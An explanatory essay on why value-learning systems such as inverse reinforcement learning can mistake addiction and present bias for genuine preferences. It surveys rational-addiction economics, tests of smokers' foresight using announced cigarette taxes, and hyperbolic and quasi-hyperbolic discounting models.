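# Addiction and present bias read as genuine preferences by value-learning systems

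## What does it take to infer what a person wants from what they do?

A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants from what they do, in order to act on those wants. Social networks do a modest version of this when they use people's past behaviour to choose which stories and advertisements to display. The method relies on people mostly doing what they prefer. Addiction makes this less reliable, because many people keep consuming things they say they want to give up. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who "smokes every day while wishing to quit" and regards the smoking as regrettable. They point out that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values.

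The smoker's record shows only that they smoked, evening after evening. To infer what the smoker wants, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's values produce their choices. If the model assumes that people do what is best by their own values, with occasional mistakes, it implies that the smoker wants to smoke. If it assumes that people often give in to immediate temptation, the same record is consistent with a strong wish to stop.

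### Revealed preference

Economists studied this inference long before computer scientists did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, so that economics would not have to refer to mental states. This approach is called revealed preference. Under the simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), option X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if they ever choose X from a set that also contains Y. The preference for X is strict if they never choose Y from a set that also contains X.

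For shopping data, the idea becomes an exact test. An economist records the prices a shopper faced and the quantities they bought on each trip. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, gives the condition under which all those purchases could have maximised a single utility function (a score for each possible basket). Roughly, the purchases must contain no cycles, in which the shopper chooses basket A when B was affordable, B when C was affordable, and then C when A was cheaper. When the data pass, the theorem also shows how to build a utility function that fits. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses this method to infer the aims of machines such as adaptive radars, and stresses that it yields a set of utility functions, because any rescaling that keeps the baskets in the same order fits equally well.

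The test checks only whether purchases are consistent, not whether the shopper is glad to have made them. A smoker who buys cigarettes as steadily as other people buy bread, and cuts back a little when the price rises, can easily pass.

On Samuelson's strict reading that objection has no force, since wanting cigarettes is nothing more than choosing them. Some economists still defend a version of this view. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, for example, argued in 2008 that standard economics does not deal with mental processes at all. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and others reply that preferences are states of mind, choices are actions, and a person's beliefs affect which choices their preferences lead to. A student's choice of degree depends on what the student thinks the degree will lead to, so the choice alone does not reveal the preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives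 the example of a guest who stays for tea when the alternative is to go home, but leaves in a hurry when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest presumably likes tea as much as before, but the offer has changed what the guest thinks of the host.

Most economists did not fully accept Samuelson's view, and a value learner meant to help people cannot be built on it either. If wanting is the same as choosing, nobody can choose what they do not want, and the model cannot represent a smoker's regret.

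### Inverse reinforcement learning

In AI, the same problem arose because it is hard to tell machines what to do. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and somebody has to write the reward function, which gives each outcome a number. This is easy for chess (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) but hard for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from a person's behaviour instead. In value learning, that function represents how much the person values each outcome. Ng and Russell defined the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as finding the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. They also noted that many reward functions will usually fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that addiction makes acute.

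The learner starts with a description of the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them, and how each action changes the situation. It then considers candidate reward functions. For each candidate R it works out how a person with those values would behave, compares this with the record, and shifts its belief towards the candidates that match:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R)

The last term is what the learner believed about R beforehand. The middle term, the probability of the choices given the values, is the behavioural model. If this model is wrong, the learner can process any amount of data correctly and still arrive at the wrong values.

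Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that inverse reinforcement learning closely matches a branch of economics that estimates preferences from sequences of decisions. The two fields developed nearly the same equations separately. They differ mainly in purpose. Economists want to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price and whether they would be better off, while AI researchers want a reward function to give a machine. In the largest published application known to Rawat and Rust, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

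Preferences are easier to infer from driving routes than from many other behaviors, since few people regularly take a route they wish they could stop taking. In an essay on how IRL goes wrong, Steinhardt and Evans stress that nobody observes a person's values directly, so nothing in the data corrects a learner that predicts actions well for the wrong reasons. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks will be right on 99 of the 100 days, and may predict better than one that has identified the goal but has some detail of the plan slightly wrong.

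Some of their other examples come closer to addiction. If a person walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes the person knew this will infer that they wanted to take a walk. In another example, an attacker strikes a pilot, and the pilot hits back by reflex. Whether that blow is evidence of what the pilot values depends on what happened in the pilot's mind beforehand, which a video of the cockpit does not show. One theory of addiction treats much drug-taking as something like that reflex.

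### Allowing for mistakes

The simple rule of revealed preference works badly for real people because their choices are not perfectly consistent. Suppose someone has both tea and coffee in the cupboard every day, and drinks tea on nine mornings and coffee on the tenth. This person has chosen each drink over the other, so the rule implies that they are indifferent between the two, which is almost certainly wrong.

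The standard remedy in both fields is to make choice a matter of probability:

P(choice) ∝ exp(α × value)

The person is more likely to choose better options, and α sets how much more likely. At α = 0 the person picks at random, and as α grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 100%. In between, the person passes up a slightly better option more often than a much better one. With two options whose values differ by 1, the person takes the better one 50% of the time at α = 0, 73% at α = 1, 88% at α = 2 and over 99% at α = 5. The technical literature often calls a person who chooses this way "Boltzmann-rational", after a formula in physics. A noise-based learner is one that uses this formula and so treats every departure from the best choice as random error.

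The formula is popular partly because it is easy to run backwards. For any two options X and Y,

log [P(X) / P(Y)] = α × (value of X − value of Y)

so a learner can count how often a person takes each option and read off the difference in value, once it has settled on α. What it recovers is only a difference. Adding the same amount to every option's value would leave behaviour unchanged.

Economists and AI researchers interpret the randomness differently. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always does what is best, but the observer cannot see every reason. On this view, the tea drinker chose coffee on the tenth morning because they had slept badly and wanted it. In the earliest probabilistic version of IRL, choosing coffee was a mistake. For a single choice, the arithmetic is the same on both readings. Both therefore imply that, as long as α is above zero, whatever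 a person does more often is what they value more, which matters a good deal for addiction.

Neither reading realistically describes how people decide. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person would have to know the value of every action perfectly to err in exactly the pattern the formula prescribes, which is an odd assumption for a formula meant to describe human failings. A more serious problem is that many human mistakes are not random. A noise-based learner can tolerate random mistakes because they cancel out over a long record, but a bias pushes choices in the same direction every time. Evans and colleagues warn that if a bias repeatedly keeps someone from choosing an option they prefer, a learner that models only noise may conclude that they never preferred it.

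### Values spread over time

A cigarette brings its pleasure now and most of its harm later, so the learner also needs to know how much weight the smoker gives to later things. The standard assumption is exponential discounting. Pick a number δ between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward that is t days away by δ to the power t. The value of a whole course of action is then

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

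where u₀ is how good today is, u₁ how good tomorrow is, and so on. With δ = 0.9, a reward of 12 tomorrow is worth 10.8 today, and beats a reward of 10 today. Now move both rewards thirty days into the future. Both shrink by the same factor, to about 0.46 and 0.42, and the larger one still wins. This holds for any δ and any delay. An exponential discounter may be very impatient, but never makes a plan and then abandons it merely because the moment has come.

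Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, call this property dynamic consistency. What a person prefers on Monday for Friday is what they will prefer on Friday, if circumstances turn out as expected. Such a person is simple to help, because their earlier and later judgements agree and so give a single standard of what is good for them. Ericson and Laibson also say flatly that the model does not describe people accurately. One well-known departure is present bias, an extra weight on whatever is immediate, which can lead a person to abandon their own plan.

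Samuelson, who proposed the discounted-utility model in 1937, called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises a discounted sum of utility, and he disavowed any connection between that sum and a person's welfare. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace how the model still became standard, largely because it was simple and resembled the familiar formula for compound interest. They also note that it usually assumes that how much a person enjoys something today does not depend on what they consumed before. Samuelson doubted that too, remarking in 1952 that the wine someone drank yesterday affects how they weigh wine against milk today. With tobacco or heroin, this effect of past use is a large part of what people mean by addiction.

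### One smoker, three accounts

Addiction violates most of the conditions that otherwise make it possible to infer what people want from what they do. Past choices change the value of present ones. The harm comes late, so whether a choice fits what the person wants depends heavily on how they weigh the future. Most importantly, people regret the choice they make most often. A learner that treats mistakes as random noise can dismiss an ordinary, rare lapse as error, but a daily smoker's supposed lapses make up nearly the whole record. The smoker's stated wish to quit conflicts with that record, but it isn't simple evidence either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an addict "may prefer not to prefer smoking", so both wishes may be real.

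The same behavior can support very different conclusions about what a person wants. For example, a learner might watch a smoker for 100 evenings and see them smoke on 90. We assign an evening without cigarettes a value of zero and set δ to 1, so there is no ordinary discounting. Substantial theory supports each of the following accounts of the smoker's behavior.

| Account | Pleasure of smoking | Later cost | How values lead to behaviour |
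|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent plan | 6 | 5 | The smoker counts the later cost in full and does what is best, except for a random error on 10% of evenings |
| Present bias | 6 | 10 | When the evening comes, the smoker counts later costs at half weight, with the same 10% random error |
| Cue | 6 | 10 | On 90% of evenings a cue (the sight of a lighter, a drink with friends) triggers smoking whatever the smoker prefers; on the rest the smoker does what is best |

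All three accounts give a 90% chance of smoking on any evening, so they fit the record equally well, but they attribute different values to the smoker. On the consistent-plan account, an evening's smoking is worth its downsides to the smoker. On the other two, it isn't, by the smoker's own reckoning, so a system that kept cigarettes stocked would be doing harm.

The ten evenings without a cigarette also mean something different under each account. If the smoker has a consistent plan, they are mistakes in which the smoker misses a small pleasure. Under present bias they are also mistakes, but the smoker ends up better off by failing to do what is tempting at that moment. On the cue account, they are the only evenings when the smoker's preferences affected what the smoker did. The learner sees only 90 evenings with a cigarette and ten without, and all three accounts lead it to expect about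 90 evenings with a cigarette in the next hundred.

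## Can an addiction be a consistent plan?

In the first of the three accounts, the smoker takes the later harm fully into account and smokes anyway. Becker and Murphy (1988) developed this idea into a detailed economic theory in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, arguing that even strong addictions usually result from forward-looking choices by people with stable preferences. By "rational" they meant only that a person makes the plan with the highest total utility over time and keeps to it. Such a person may still care little about the distant future. If the theory is right, a value learner is correct to conclude that someone it sees smoking every day wants to smoke.

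### A stock that fills and drains

For addictive goods, Becker and Murphy let past consumption affect present enjoyment. In their model, utility at time t depends on three things:

u(t) = u[c(t), S(t), y(t)]

Here c is current consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is the addictive stock, a measure of past consumption. The stock grows with use and decays at a rate d:

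change in S = c − dS

For example, if someone smokes 20 cigarettes a day and a tenth of the stock decays each day, the stock settles at 200, where the 20 units lost each day match the 20 added. If they then quit, about half of it is gone after a week.

When the good is harmful, a larger stock makes the person worse off and can reduce their earnings. It also makes a given amount of the drug less satisfying (tolerance) and increases the benefit of having one more unit (reinforcement). These two effects can occur together. Suppose a new smoker's wellbeing is 10 without a cigarette and 11 with one, and a heavy smoker's is 4 without and 8 with. The heavy smoker feels worse than the new smoker even while smoking, but gains four times as much from the cigarette.

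The person in the model foresees all this. They choose a path of consumption for the rest of their life, giving utility t years away a weight of e^(−σt). This is exponential discounting in continuous time, and a higher σ means more impatience. When they decide whether to smoke, they weigh the benefit of a cigarette against its full price:

full price = market price + money value of the future harm

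If a cigarette costs 50 cents and the person values the later harm at 70 cents, its full price is $1.20, and they smoke it only if it is worth at least that much to them now. The later harm adds less to the full price for impatient people, and for goods whose effects wear off quickly. A beneficial habit, such as jogging, brings a later gain, which lowers its full price.

### When use leads to more use

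Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. For this to happen, past cigarettes must make the next one more attractive, but that alone is not enough. The full price also rises as the stock grows, because further damage hurts more when there is already a lot of it. Use leads to more use only if the benefit rises faster than the full price. Economists call this adjacent complementarity. In the version of the model that Becker and Murphy solve exactly, it holds when

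(σ + 2d) × α_cS > −α_SS

The term α_cS is how much one more unit of stock raises the benefit of one more unit of consumption, and −α_SS is how much it raises the harm from the next unit of stock.

Suppose these are 0.4 and 0.3, with σ at 0.1 and d at 0.5. The left side is then 1.1 × 0.4 = 0.44, which is more than 0.3, so the habit strengthens itself. If the stock instead decays at a rate of only 0.1, the left side falls to 0.12, and the same person does not become addicted. Each cigarette still makes the next one more appealing, but the harm lasts so much longer that they cut back as it builds up.

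A higher σ makes the condition easier to meet, so impatient people are more prone to harmful addictions. But the condition can hold even when σ is zero, so impatience is not necessary. If σ is high enough, a person ignores the future altogether. Becker and Murphy's definition still counts this person as rational, though they themselves ask whether the word fits.

### Tipping points

A habit is in a steady state when new consumption exactly replaces the stock that decays. If complementarity is weak, the steady state is stable, and someone who smokes more than usual for a while gradually returns to it. If complementarity is strong enough, the steady state is unstable and is a tipping point. Suppose the tipping point is the stock that five cigarettes a day would maintain. A person with a slightly larger stock will plan to smoke more and more, perhaps settling at twenty a day, while a person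 with a slightly smaller stock will smoke less and less until they stop.

Therefore, few people would stay near five a day. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why cigarette and cocaine consumption is bimodal, with most people using either none or a lot. Drinking is spread more evenly, presumably because many drinkers are not addicted.

Tipping points also explain how a temporary event can cause a lasting addiction. Becker and Murphy give the example of a soldier who takes heroin under extreme stress in Vietnam. Without the war, the soldier's stock would have stayed below the tipping point. By the time the soldier comes home, the stock may be above that point, and continuing to use heroin is then the best plan even though the stress is over. Most of the veterans who had become addicted gave up drugs after returning, but many did not, and others became dependent on alcohol. The theory allows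 for all of these outcomes, depending on each soldier's stock on returning. But nobody can observe that stock directly, so the example illustrates the theory without testing it.

A consistent plan can include quitting "cold turkey", although a careful planner might be expected to taper off. When complementarity is very strong, a cigarette today is worth much more if the person will also smoke heavily in future, so a moderate habit is worse than either smoking heavily or not smoking at all. A small price rise can then make it best to stop at once. The person accepts severe short-term discomfort in exchange for a larger long-term gain, and Becker and Murphy see no need to bring in weak will. They explain binges by adding a second stock. In their example of overeating, appetite builds up quickly and increases eating until the slower build-up of weight makes it worth cutting back. Eating rises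 again once weight has fallen far enough.

### Unhappy addicts who say they want to quit

Some critics objected that if addicts are maximising their utility, they should be happy, and many are not. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, for example after a divorce or a death. Maximising utility means making the best of a situation that may be bad. On their account, addicts "would be even more unhappy" if somebody stopped them from consuming the drug.

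This answers the objection, but it does not show that the drug is the best available option. Someone who drinks to cope with grief and someone made miserable by drinking may both be unhappy and drink every day. A system that locked away the alcohol would harm the first person and might help the second. The theory assumes that both are like the first.

Becker and Murphy treat the stated wish to quit similarly, comparing a smoker who wants to stop but cannot with a single person who wants to marry but cannot. They argue that either person will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term drawbacks. On their account, someone who tries a smoking clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, and goes back to cigarettes each time is experimenting with ways to make quitting less painful. A value learner that accepted this reading would treat the smoker's wish to stop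 as real but conditional on quitting becoming easier, and would infer that they prefer to smoke while quitting is this hard.

Ole Rogeberg, an economist and one of the theory's main critics, explains in *Addiction Classics* (2020) that under the theory, addiction is a kind of rational behaviour and needs no more attention from government than any other consumption.

### Responses to prices and health warnings

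Addicts respond to prices. Economists measure this with the price elasticity, the percentage change in consumption for each 1% rise in price. Most estimates for cigarettes that Becker and Murphy cite are between 0.4 and 0.5 in size, so a 10% price rise reduces smoking by 4 to 5%. Their own model gave a long-run figure of about 0.6. The average was 0.48 in a later meta-analysis of 523 studies, which *Price Isn't Everything* (Rees-Jones and Rozema, 2023) uses as a benchmark.

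More recent data also show a response. In *Cigarette Taxes and the Household Budget*, a May 2025 working paper summarised in a Cato Institute research brief, Michael Darden and colleagues estimate that a $1 tax rise reduced the share of US households buying cigarettes by 5.5%. Smokers who kept buying spent 8.7% more on cigarettes over the next three months.

These findings count against the idea that addicts will buy their drug at any price. They are much weaker evidence about planning, because a smoker who thinks only about tonight still notices tonight's price. *A Dynamic Model of Rational Addiction* reports that the estimated price response of cigarette purchases is about 35% larger when the model accounts for addiction. But the model assumes smokers plan ahead, so the result cannot show that they do.

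Reactions to health warnings are better evidence of foresight, since most of the harm is decades away. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, consumption per person had fallen by 34%. Between 1964 and 1975, the smoking rate among men aged 21 to 24 also fell by more than a third, although people often regard the young as especially impatient. This is hard to explain if nearly all smokers ignore the future. Becker and Murphy concede, though, that people who quit or never began may have been less short-sighted than those who kept smoking or started later. The preferences of this second group are also the hardest to infer.

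### Do people smoke less before a price rise?

The theory's more distinctive prediction is that people respond to an expected price rise before it happens. A smoker who learns that cigarettes will cost more next year will plan to smoke less then. That makes the habit less worth maintaining now, so they should cut back before the price changes, whereas a smoker who ignores the future would wait.

*An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1994) tested this with annual cigarette sales and prices in US states from 1955 to 1985. Higher prices in the next year went with lower sales in the current year. The long-run price response was almost twice the short-run response, as the theory predicts for a habit that takes time to run down. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) used interviews with individual adults and also found that smokers as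 a whole were not short-sighted, though younger and less educated people were much more short-sighted than others.

Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) identified several problems with this kind of test. Smokers could seldom have known next year's price, because legislators passed only 8 of the 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 a year or more in advance. The data also recorded sales to shops rather than how much people smoked. And if taxes rose steadily in the states where smoking was falling fastest, next year's tax would be linked to this year's smoking even if nobody looked ahead. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend, the result reversed, and a higher tax next year went with more smoking this year.

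Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the same standard model to ordinary foods, and milk, eggs and oranges all came out as rationally addictive. The model relates this year's consumption to last year's and next year's. People buy similar amounts of milk each year, and that persistence can look like planning. In their simulations, false positives were likely whenever consumption was highly persistent, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was related to demand. A simpler equation that omits next year's consumption avoids the problem with milk, and cigarette data are still consistent with rational addiction when it is used. The milk result therefore discredits the usual test and many of the findings that relied on it, but does not refute the theory.

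### Taxes announced but not yet in force

Gruber and Köszegi designed a better test. US states often pass a cigarette tax some months before it takes effect. During the gap, smokers can know the price will rise but still pay the old one. If they smoke less during those months, they are probably looking ahead.

The test needed monthly figures on smoking itself, which are rare. Gruber and Köszegi found them in birth records, which covered about 4 million births a year and from 1989 included how much each mother smoked. The women smoked an average of 1.92 cigarettes a day, counting the 84% who did not smoke. For each dollar of tax that legislators had passed but not yet imposed, this average fell by 0.344 cigarettes (with a standard error of 0.142). An announced rise of 25 cents would therefore reduce smoking by about 4.5% before anyone paid it. Allowing each state its own trend had reversed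 the earlier result, but here the effect remained about four-fifths as large.

Sales moved in the opposite direction. California announced in November 1988 that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales went from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December as smokers stocked up, then fell to around 6. Stocking up also shows foresight, but it has nothing to do with addiction, since people also stock up on coffee before a price rise. Gruber and Köszegi also checked whether shops had raised prices early, which could have reduced smoking without any foresight. In Alaska, the price rose by only 4 cents in the quarter before a 70-cent tax took effect, and by 88 cents in the quarter when it did.

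Rees-Jones and Rozema repeated the test on 150 tax changes between 1989 and 2009. They suspected that new taxes come with other pressures on smokers, and found that both news coverage of cigarettes and restrictions on where people could smoke increased around the time of a tax change. Without controlling for these pressures, they estimated that each dollar of announced tax reduced smoking by about 8% before it took effect, a result like Gruber and Köszegi's. After they controlled for news coverage, anti-smoking funding, smoking bans and tobacco companies' political donations, the estimate fell to about 3%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Smoking had also been declining gradually since well before most of the taxes passed, with no clear drop when they did.

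Rees-Jones and Rozema stress that they have not ruled out foresight. Some smokers may have expected the tax before the vote, and news about health could itself have made people think about the future. Still, the best-designed test of the theory no longer clearly supports it. Its subjects were also women who had just given birth, a group with unusual reasons to smoke less.

### Other predictions

Kaestner and Callison (2018), in *An Assessment of the Forward-Looking Hypothesis of the Demand for Cigarettes*, avoided the problem of future prices by asking which smokers respond most to a tax already in force. They reasoned that a forward-looking smoker who cuts back also gains future health, which offsets part of the price rise. The offset should be smaller, and so the response to the tax larger, among people who care little about the future or whose health suffers little from smoking. More addicted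 smokers should also respond more, because smoking less now reduces the benefit of smoking later. They tested these predictions on 38 state tax increases of at least 50 cents, comparing each state with others that had similar smoking rates and no tax change.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| More addicted smokers respond more | After a $1 rise, the share of remaining smokers who lit up within 15 minutes of waking fell by 5.7% |
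| People who care less about the future respond more | Supported: people without health insurance or a flu shot responded more |
| People whose health suffers less from smoking respond more | No difference by self-rated health |
| People with lower incomes respond more | In one of two surveys, people with higher incomes responded more; the other showed no difference |

Kaestner and Callison conclude that the results generally support forward-looking behaviour, but the support looks weaker than that. Smoking soon after waking is a sign of strong addiction, but it could become less common after a tax because people smoke less and become less dependent, whether or not they planned to. Lacking insurance or a flu shot is an indirect measure of impatience, and self-rated health is a poor guide to how much smoking harms someone. The income result contradicts the prediction, though ordinary models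 of demand don't explain it either.

### Can anyone really plan an addiction?

Rogeberg mainly objects to what the theory assumes about people. In a message that the statistician Andrew Gelman posted on a blog (Gelman, 2009), Rogeberg points out that, according to the theory, people inject growing amounts of heroin because they have worked out that this maximises their lifetime utility. In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004), he calls such theories "empirically unfalsifiable" and argues that economists defend their unrealistic assumptions with stories made up for the purpose.

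The first charge goes too far, since smokers could have failed to respond to announced taxes, and that would have counted against the theory. But much of the theory is very flexible. A researcher can explain a relapse as a trial of one method of quitting, addiction under stress as the crossing of a tipping point, and disregard for the future as a high σ. The theory can therefore be made to fit almost any individual history.

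An economist might reply that nobody has to do the calculations consciously, as long as people behave as if they had. That may be good enough for forecasting cigarette sales, but a value learner also needs the model to be right about why people smoke.

The philosopher Jon Elster argues that theories that treat addiction as a consistent plan are incoherent in how they handle preferences, and that they do not fit many addicts' ambivalence or wish for more self-control. Becker and Murphy mention Elster among those who picture addiction as a struggle between rival personalities, one of which joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other. Their own theory gives the addict a single set of preferences. This can explain why a smoker buys nicotine gum, which makes quitting less unpleasant. Gruber and Köszegi point out that it cannot easily explain why a smoker would arrange to be punished for smoking.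 A smoker who will keep to a plan to quit gains nothing from the punishment.

### Foresight is not the same as consistency

Gruber produced some of the best evidence that smokers look ahead, but later wrote in *Smoking's 'Internalities'* that the rational model has "little evidence to recommend it". These positions are compatible because Becker and Murphy assume both that people consider the future and that they carry out their own plans, and the announced-tax test covers only the first assumption. Gruber and Köszegi showed that a present-biased smoker would respond to future prices in nearly the same way, although their model justifies a tax at least a dollar a pack higher. Piccoli and Tiezzi, in *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, call this overlap one of the main empirical problems with the theory.

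The present-biased smoker from the earlier example illustrates the difference. An evening's smoking gives them a pleasure of 6 and a later harm of 10, which they count at half weight, as 5, so they usually smoke. Now suppose the government announces a tax for next year. Smoking tonight helps keep up a habit that will soon be more expensive, which adds 3 to the later harm. The smoker counts the new total of 13 as 6.5, which is more than 6, so they usually abstain, months before the tax takes effect. A researcher would correctly record this as forward-looking behaviour. But at full weight, the original harm of 10 already outweighed the pleasure of 6, so by the smoker's own reckoning they would have been better off quitting before anyone proposed the tax.

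## How does present bias lead people to consume what they planned to avoid?

A present-biased smoker gives anything later than now half weight, so smoking tonight is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1, and the smoker lights up. The pleasure and harm of smoking tomorrow both lie in the future, so both get half weight, and today the smoker values smoking tomorrow at 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2. The smoker therefore plans to abstain tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the pleasure counts in full again, the total returns to +1, and the smoker drops the plan. This can repeat every day for years, even if the smoker sincerely intends to quit each time.

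### Two formulas for present bias

The older formula is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Psychologists first used such curves to describe animal behaviour, and later found that they also fit people's choices. A higher k means steeper discounting. With k = 1, a reward has a weight of 1 today, 1/2 tomorrow and 1/3 the day after. The weight falls quickly at first and then very slowly, dropping only from 1/31 to 1/32 between day 30 and day 31.

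Given the earlier choice between a reward of 10 on one day and 12 on the next, an exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 prefers the 12 however far away the two days are. The hyperbolic discounter values 12 tomorrow at only 6, and so prefers 10 today. But if both rewards are thirty days further off, the hyperbolic discounter values them at 0.32 and 0.38, and prefers the larger one.

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, popularised a simpler version, which he called quasi-hyperbolic. Its weights are

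1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here δ is ordinary discounting, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is an extra factor applied to everything later than now. When β is 1, the formula is the same as exponential discounting. The smoker in the example has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1. Laibson took the formula from a 1968 model of how much each generation cares about the next. He preferred it to the hyperbolic curve because it is nearly as easy to work with as the exponential one. The drawback is that anyone using the formula has to decide how long "now" lasts, and an evening, a week and a month give different answers.

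### Why only exponential discounting never reverses a plan

A person who cares half as much about tomorrow as about today, but nearly as much about day 31 as about day 30, will plan to wait for some larger, later rewards and then refuse to wait when the time comes. For example, they will plan to pass up a reward of 10 on day 30 for a reward of 12 on day 31, but when day 30 arrives they will take the 10. Only exponential discounting, in which the weight on a reward shrinks by the same proportion with each day of delay, rules out these reversals.

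The economist Robert Strotz proved this in the 1950s. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a short modern proof in *Time Consistent Discounting* and point out that the result covers only weights that depend on delay. Someone who cares equally about every day up to a fixed date, and not at all about later days, will also never reverse a plan.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate a reversal with a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16 one step later, and the benefit is worth +30 one step after that. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1, so the person joins. Once they are at the gym, exercising counts as the full −16 while the benefit is worth only +15, so they go home. They have paid for a membership they do not use, which is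 worse than never joining, whether judged before joining or at the gym. Skalse and Abate add that the "best" behaviour for such a person is no longer clear, since it depends on when it is judged.

### People who foresee their own bias, and people who don't

A present-biased person's behaviour depends on whether they expect to break their plans. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares two extremes: a naive person, who expects to follow today's plan tomorrow, and a sophisticated person, who knows exactly how biased they will be. The sophisticated person has to treat their future self almost as another person, whose behaviour they can predict and influence but not control. Only they have any use for a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalises their own later choices.

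Most people are probably somewhere between naive and sophisticated about their own present bias. People join alcohol clinics and bet with friends that they will stop smoking, which suggests some sophistication. But young smokers are too optimistic about quitting. Gruber and Köszegi cite US figures in which 56% of high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, the seniors who expected to quit were slightly more likely to be smoking five years later (74%) than those who expected to continue (72%).

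Foreseeing the problem doesn't always help a person handle addictive goods better. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, study a model in which a person decides in each period only whether to take the drug, and in which abstaining is harder after recent use. The smoker example shows how this works if we add a withdrawal discomfort of 3 for going without cigarettes on the evening after smoking.

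A naive non-smoker expects to abstain tomorrow, so they expect smoking tonight to bring the later harm of 10 and then withdrawal of 3. At half weight, the total of 13 counts as 6.5, which is more than the pleasure of 6, so they never start. A sophisticated non-smoker expects to smoke tomorrow whatever they do tonight, so they expect no withdrawal. The remaining harm of 10 counts as 5, so they smoke. Both people have the same preferences and would be better off abstaining by their own long-run judgement, but only the one with the more accurate view of the future takes up smoking.

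This pessimism is justified, as reasoning backwards from the end of life shows. On the last evening, the person will certainly smoke because the harm will never arrive. On the evening before, they know they will smoke the next evening, so they expect no withdrawal and smoke too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier evening, back to tonight.

Naivety does more harm once a person is addicted. For a naive smoker, a cigarette tonight brings pleasure worth 6 and avoids withdrawal worth 3, a total of 9. The later harm of 13 still counts as only 6.5, so they smoke and plan to quit tomorrow. Today, that plan looks worthwhile because it avoids 13 and gives up only 9. But tomorrow they face the same choice and put it off again. With these numbers, a sophisticated smoker stays addicted too. But O'Donoghue and Rabin find that heavily addicted people are generally more likely to quit if they are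 sophisticated, because they know that waiting until tomorrow may mean never quitting.

### Starting young

Foresight can also stop someone from starting. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, smoking is worth 8 to a person in the first period, when they are young, and 1 in every later period. A person who smoked in the previous period loses 3 if they keep smoking and 12 if they stop. With β at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, the next period gets a weight of 0.45.

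A naive young person plans to smoke once and then quit. They count the future loss from quitting as 0.45 × 12 = 5.4, which is less than the gain of 8 from smoking, so they start. In the next period, smoking again leaves them at 1 − 3 = −2, while quitting would leave them at −12. Smoking is better by 10 for now, and they still count the loss from quitting one period later as only 5.4, so they keep postponing it and never quit. A sophisticated young person sees that one cigarette would lead to a lifetime of smoking, at −2 per period. Measured from the next period, this is a total loss of 20, which they count as 0.45 × 20 = 9. This is more than 8, so they don't start.

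O'Donoghue and Rabin think this case is more realistic than the one in which resistance looks hopeless, because people are usually most tempted by drugs when they are young or going through a crisis. They conclude that present bias is a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only when people are at least partly naive about it. If δ is 0.95, a fully addicted naive person can lose up to 20 times as much as someone equally biased who can commit to a plan at the outset.

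The naive smoker's plan to quit tomorrow is sincere, which matters for a value learner. In Becker and Murphy's theory, a smoker who says they want to quit means they would quit if it were easier. A naive present-biased smoker wants to quit even though it is as hard as it is, and is mistaken only about whether they will.

### Present bias in the rational addiction model

Gruber and Köszegi added the present-bias parameter β to Becker and Murphy's model, keeping its addictive stock and forward-looking smoker. They worked mainly with sophisticated smokers, who anticipate their own future present bias.

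Smokers in Gruber and Köszegi's model still cut back before an expected price rise, for the same reason as Becker and Murphy's, provided cigarettes are addictive enough. But any smoker also has some reason to smoke while cigarettes are cheap, and a sophisticated one may smoke more now because the higher price will restrain them later. Gruber and Köszegi had to assume that this second effect was not too strong, since otherwise a permanent price rise could make people smoke much more immediately.

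The early response also depends on smokers being able to cut down gradually. In a model like O'Donoghue and Rabin's, where a person either smokes or doesn't, quitting before the price rises is no easier than quitting when it does, so everyone waits. A lack of response to an announced tax before it takes effect would therefore not prove that smokers are short-sighted.

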